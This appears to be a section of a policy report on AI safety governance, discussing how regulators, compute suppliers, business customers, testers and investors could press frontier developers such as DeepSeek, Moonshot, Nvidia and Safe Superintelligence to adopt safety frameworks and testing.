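Reviewers found that leading developers' own promises allow them to relax safeguards if competitors don't apply similar ones. As long as DeepSeek or xAI does little, Anthropic and OpenAI have an excuse for doing less. Pressing DeepSeek and xAI to do more could therefore remove that excuse, even if their own models aren't yet the most dangerous.

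Which developer a critic should watch depends on what the critic wants. Someone who can run difficult tests for a new kind of danger should start with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the danger will probably appear there first. Someone asking for a published framework will gain more by pressing Alibaba or Mistral, which have none, than by pressing Anthropic to revise its own a sixth time. Critics of the leading developers can also put pressure on regulators. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

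### Who can press the developers that the laws miss

The Chinese government has the most power over **Chinese developers**. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies that break China's binding rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of their turnover, removed from app stores, or lose their licences. No binding national rule yet deals explicitly with frontier risks, though a government framework suggests that standards are coming. Foreign critics have little influence over this, but Chinese researchers may have more. Yi Zeng, one of the index's seven reviewers, directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

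Suppliers of computing power could also set conditions. The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a large part of the capacity behind its Kimi models, under an agreement with Alibaba. Alibaba could in principle require safety tests in return, but it has no obvious reason to, since it sells competing models and has published no framework itself.

Business customers abroad are a more realistic source of pressure. A bank that wants to use GLM or Kimi can ask for test results before it signs a contract, or ask its cloud host to run the tests. Buyers sometimes reject a model over its origins. National Law Review reports that South Korea dropped Naver from its national model programme for relying on components that others had trained. That decision was about independence, not safety, but it shows a large buyer can enforce a condition that no frontier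 law contains.

Researchers can also test open-weight models, as the US government did with DeepSeek's. Gray Swan's tracker now covers Z.ai and Moonshot. Such tests can warn customers even if the developer ignores the results. Europe's regulators have had one modest success, when DeepSeek promised Italy's competition authority clearer warnings about false answers.

**Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia** have shareholders, government contracts and large business customers, so critics who know what to ask can press them easily. The simplest question is whether they have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's work with Gray Swan on benchmarks is a documented case of a developer cooperating with testers who found that its model performed poorly, though it isn't clear that the poor result led to the cooperation.

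The White House may also add pressure. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Nvidia, unlike Microsoft, signed the accord that called for such auditors, so it may have to hire one even if it isn't a frontier developer under state law.

**Laboratories with little revenue.** Safe Superintelligence has no customers to lose and no public model to test, so critics can only put pressure on it through its investors and staff. An investor putting in hundreds of millions of dollars can ask for a safety framework, a board committee or a promise to report incidents as a condition. No investor is widely known to have done so at Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines or Reflection. Nvidia has reportedly invested in all three, so its shareholders could reasonably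 ask what conditions it set.
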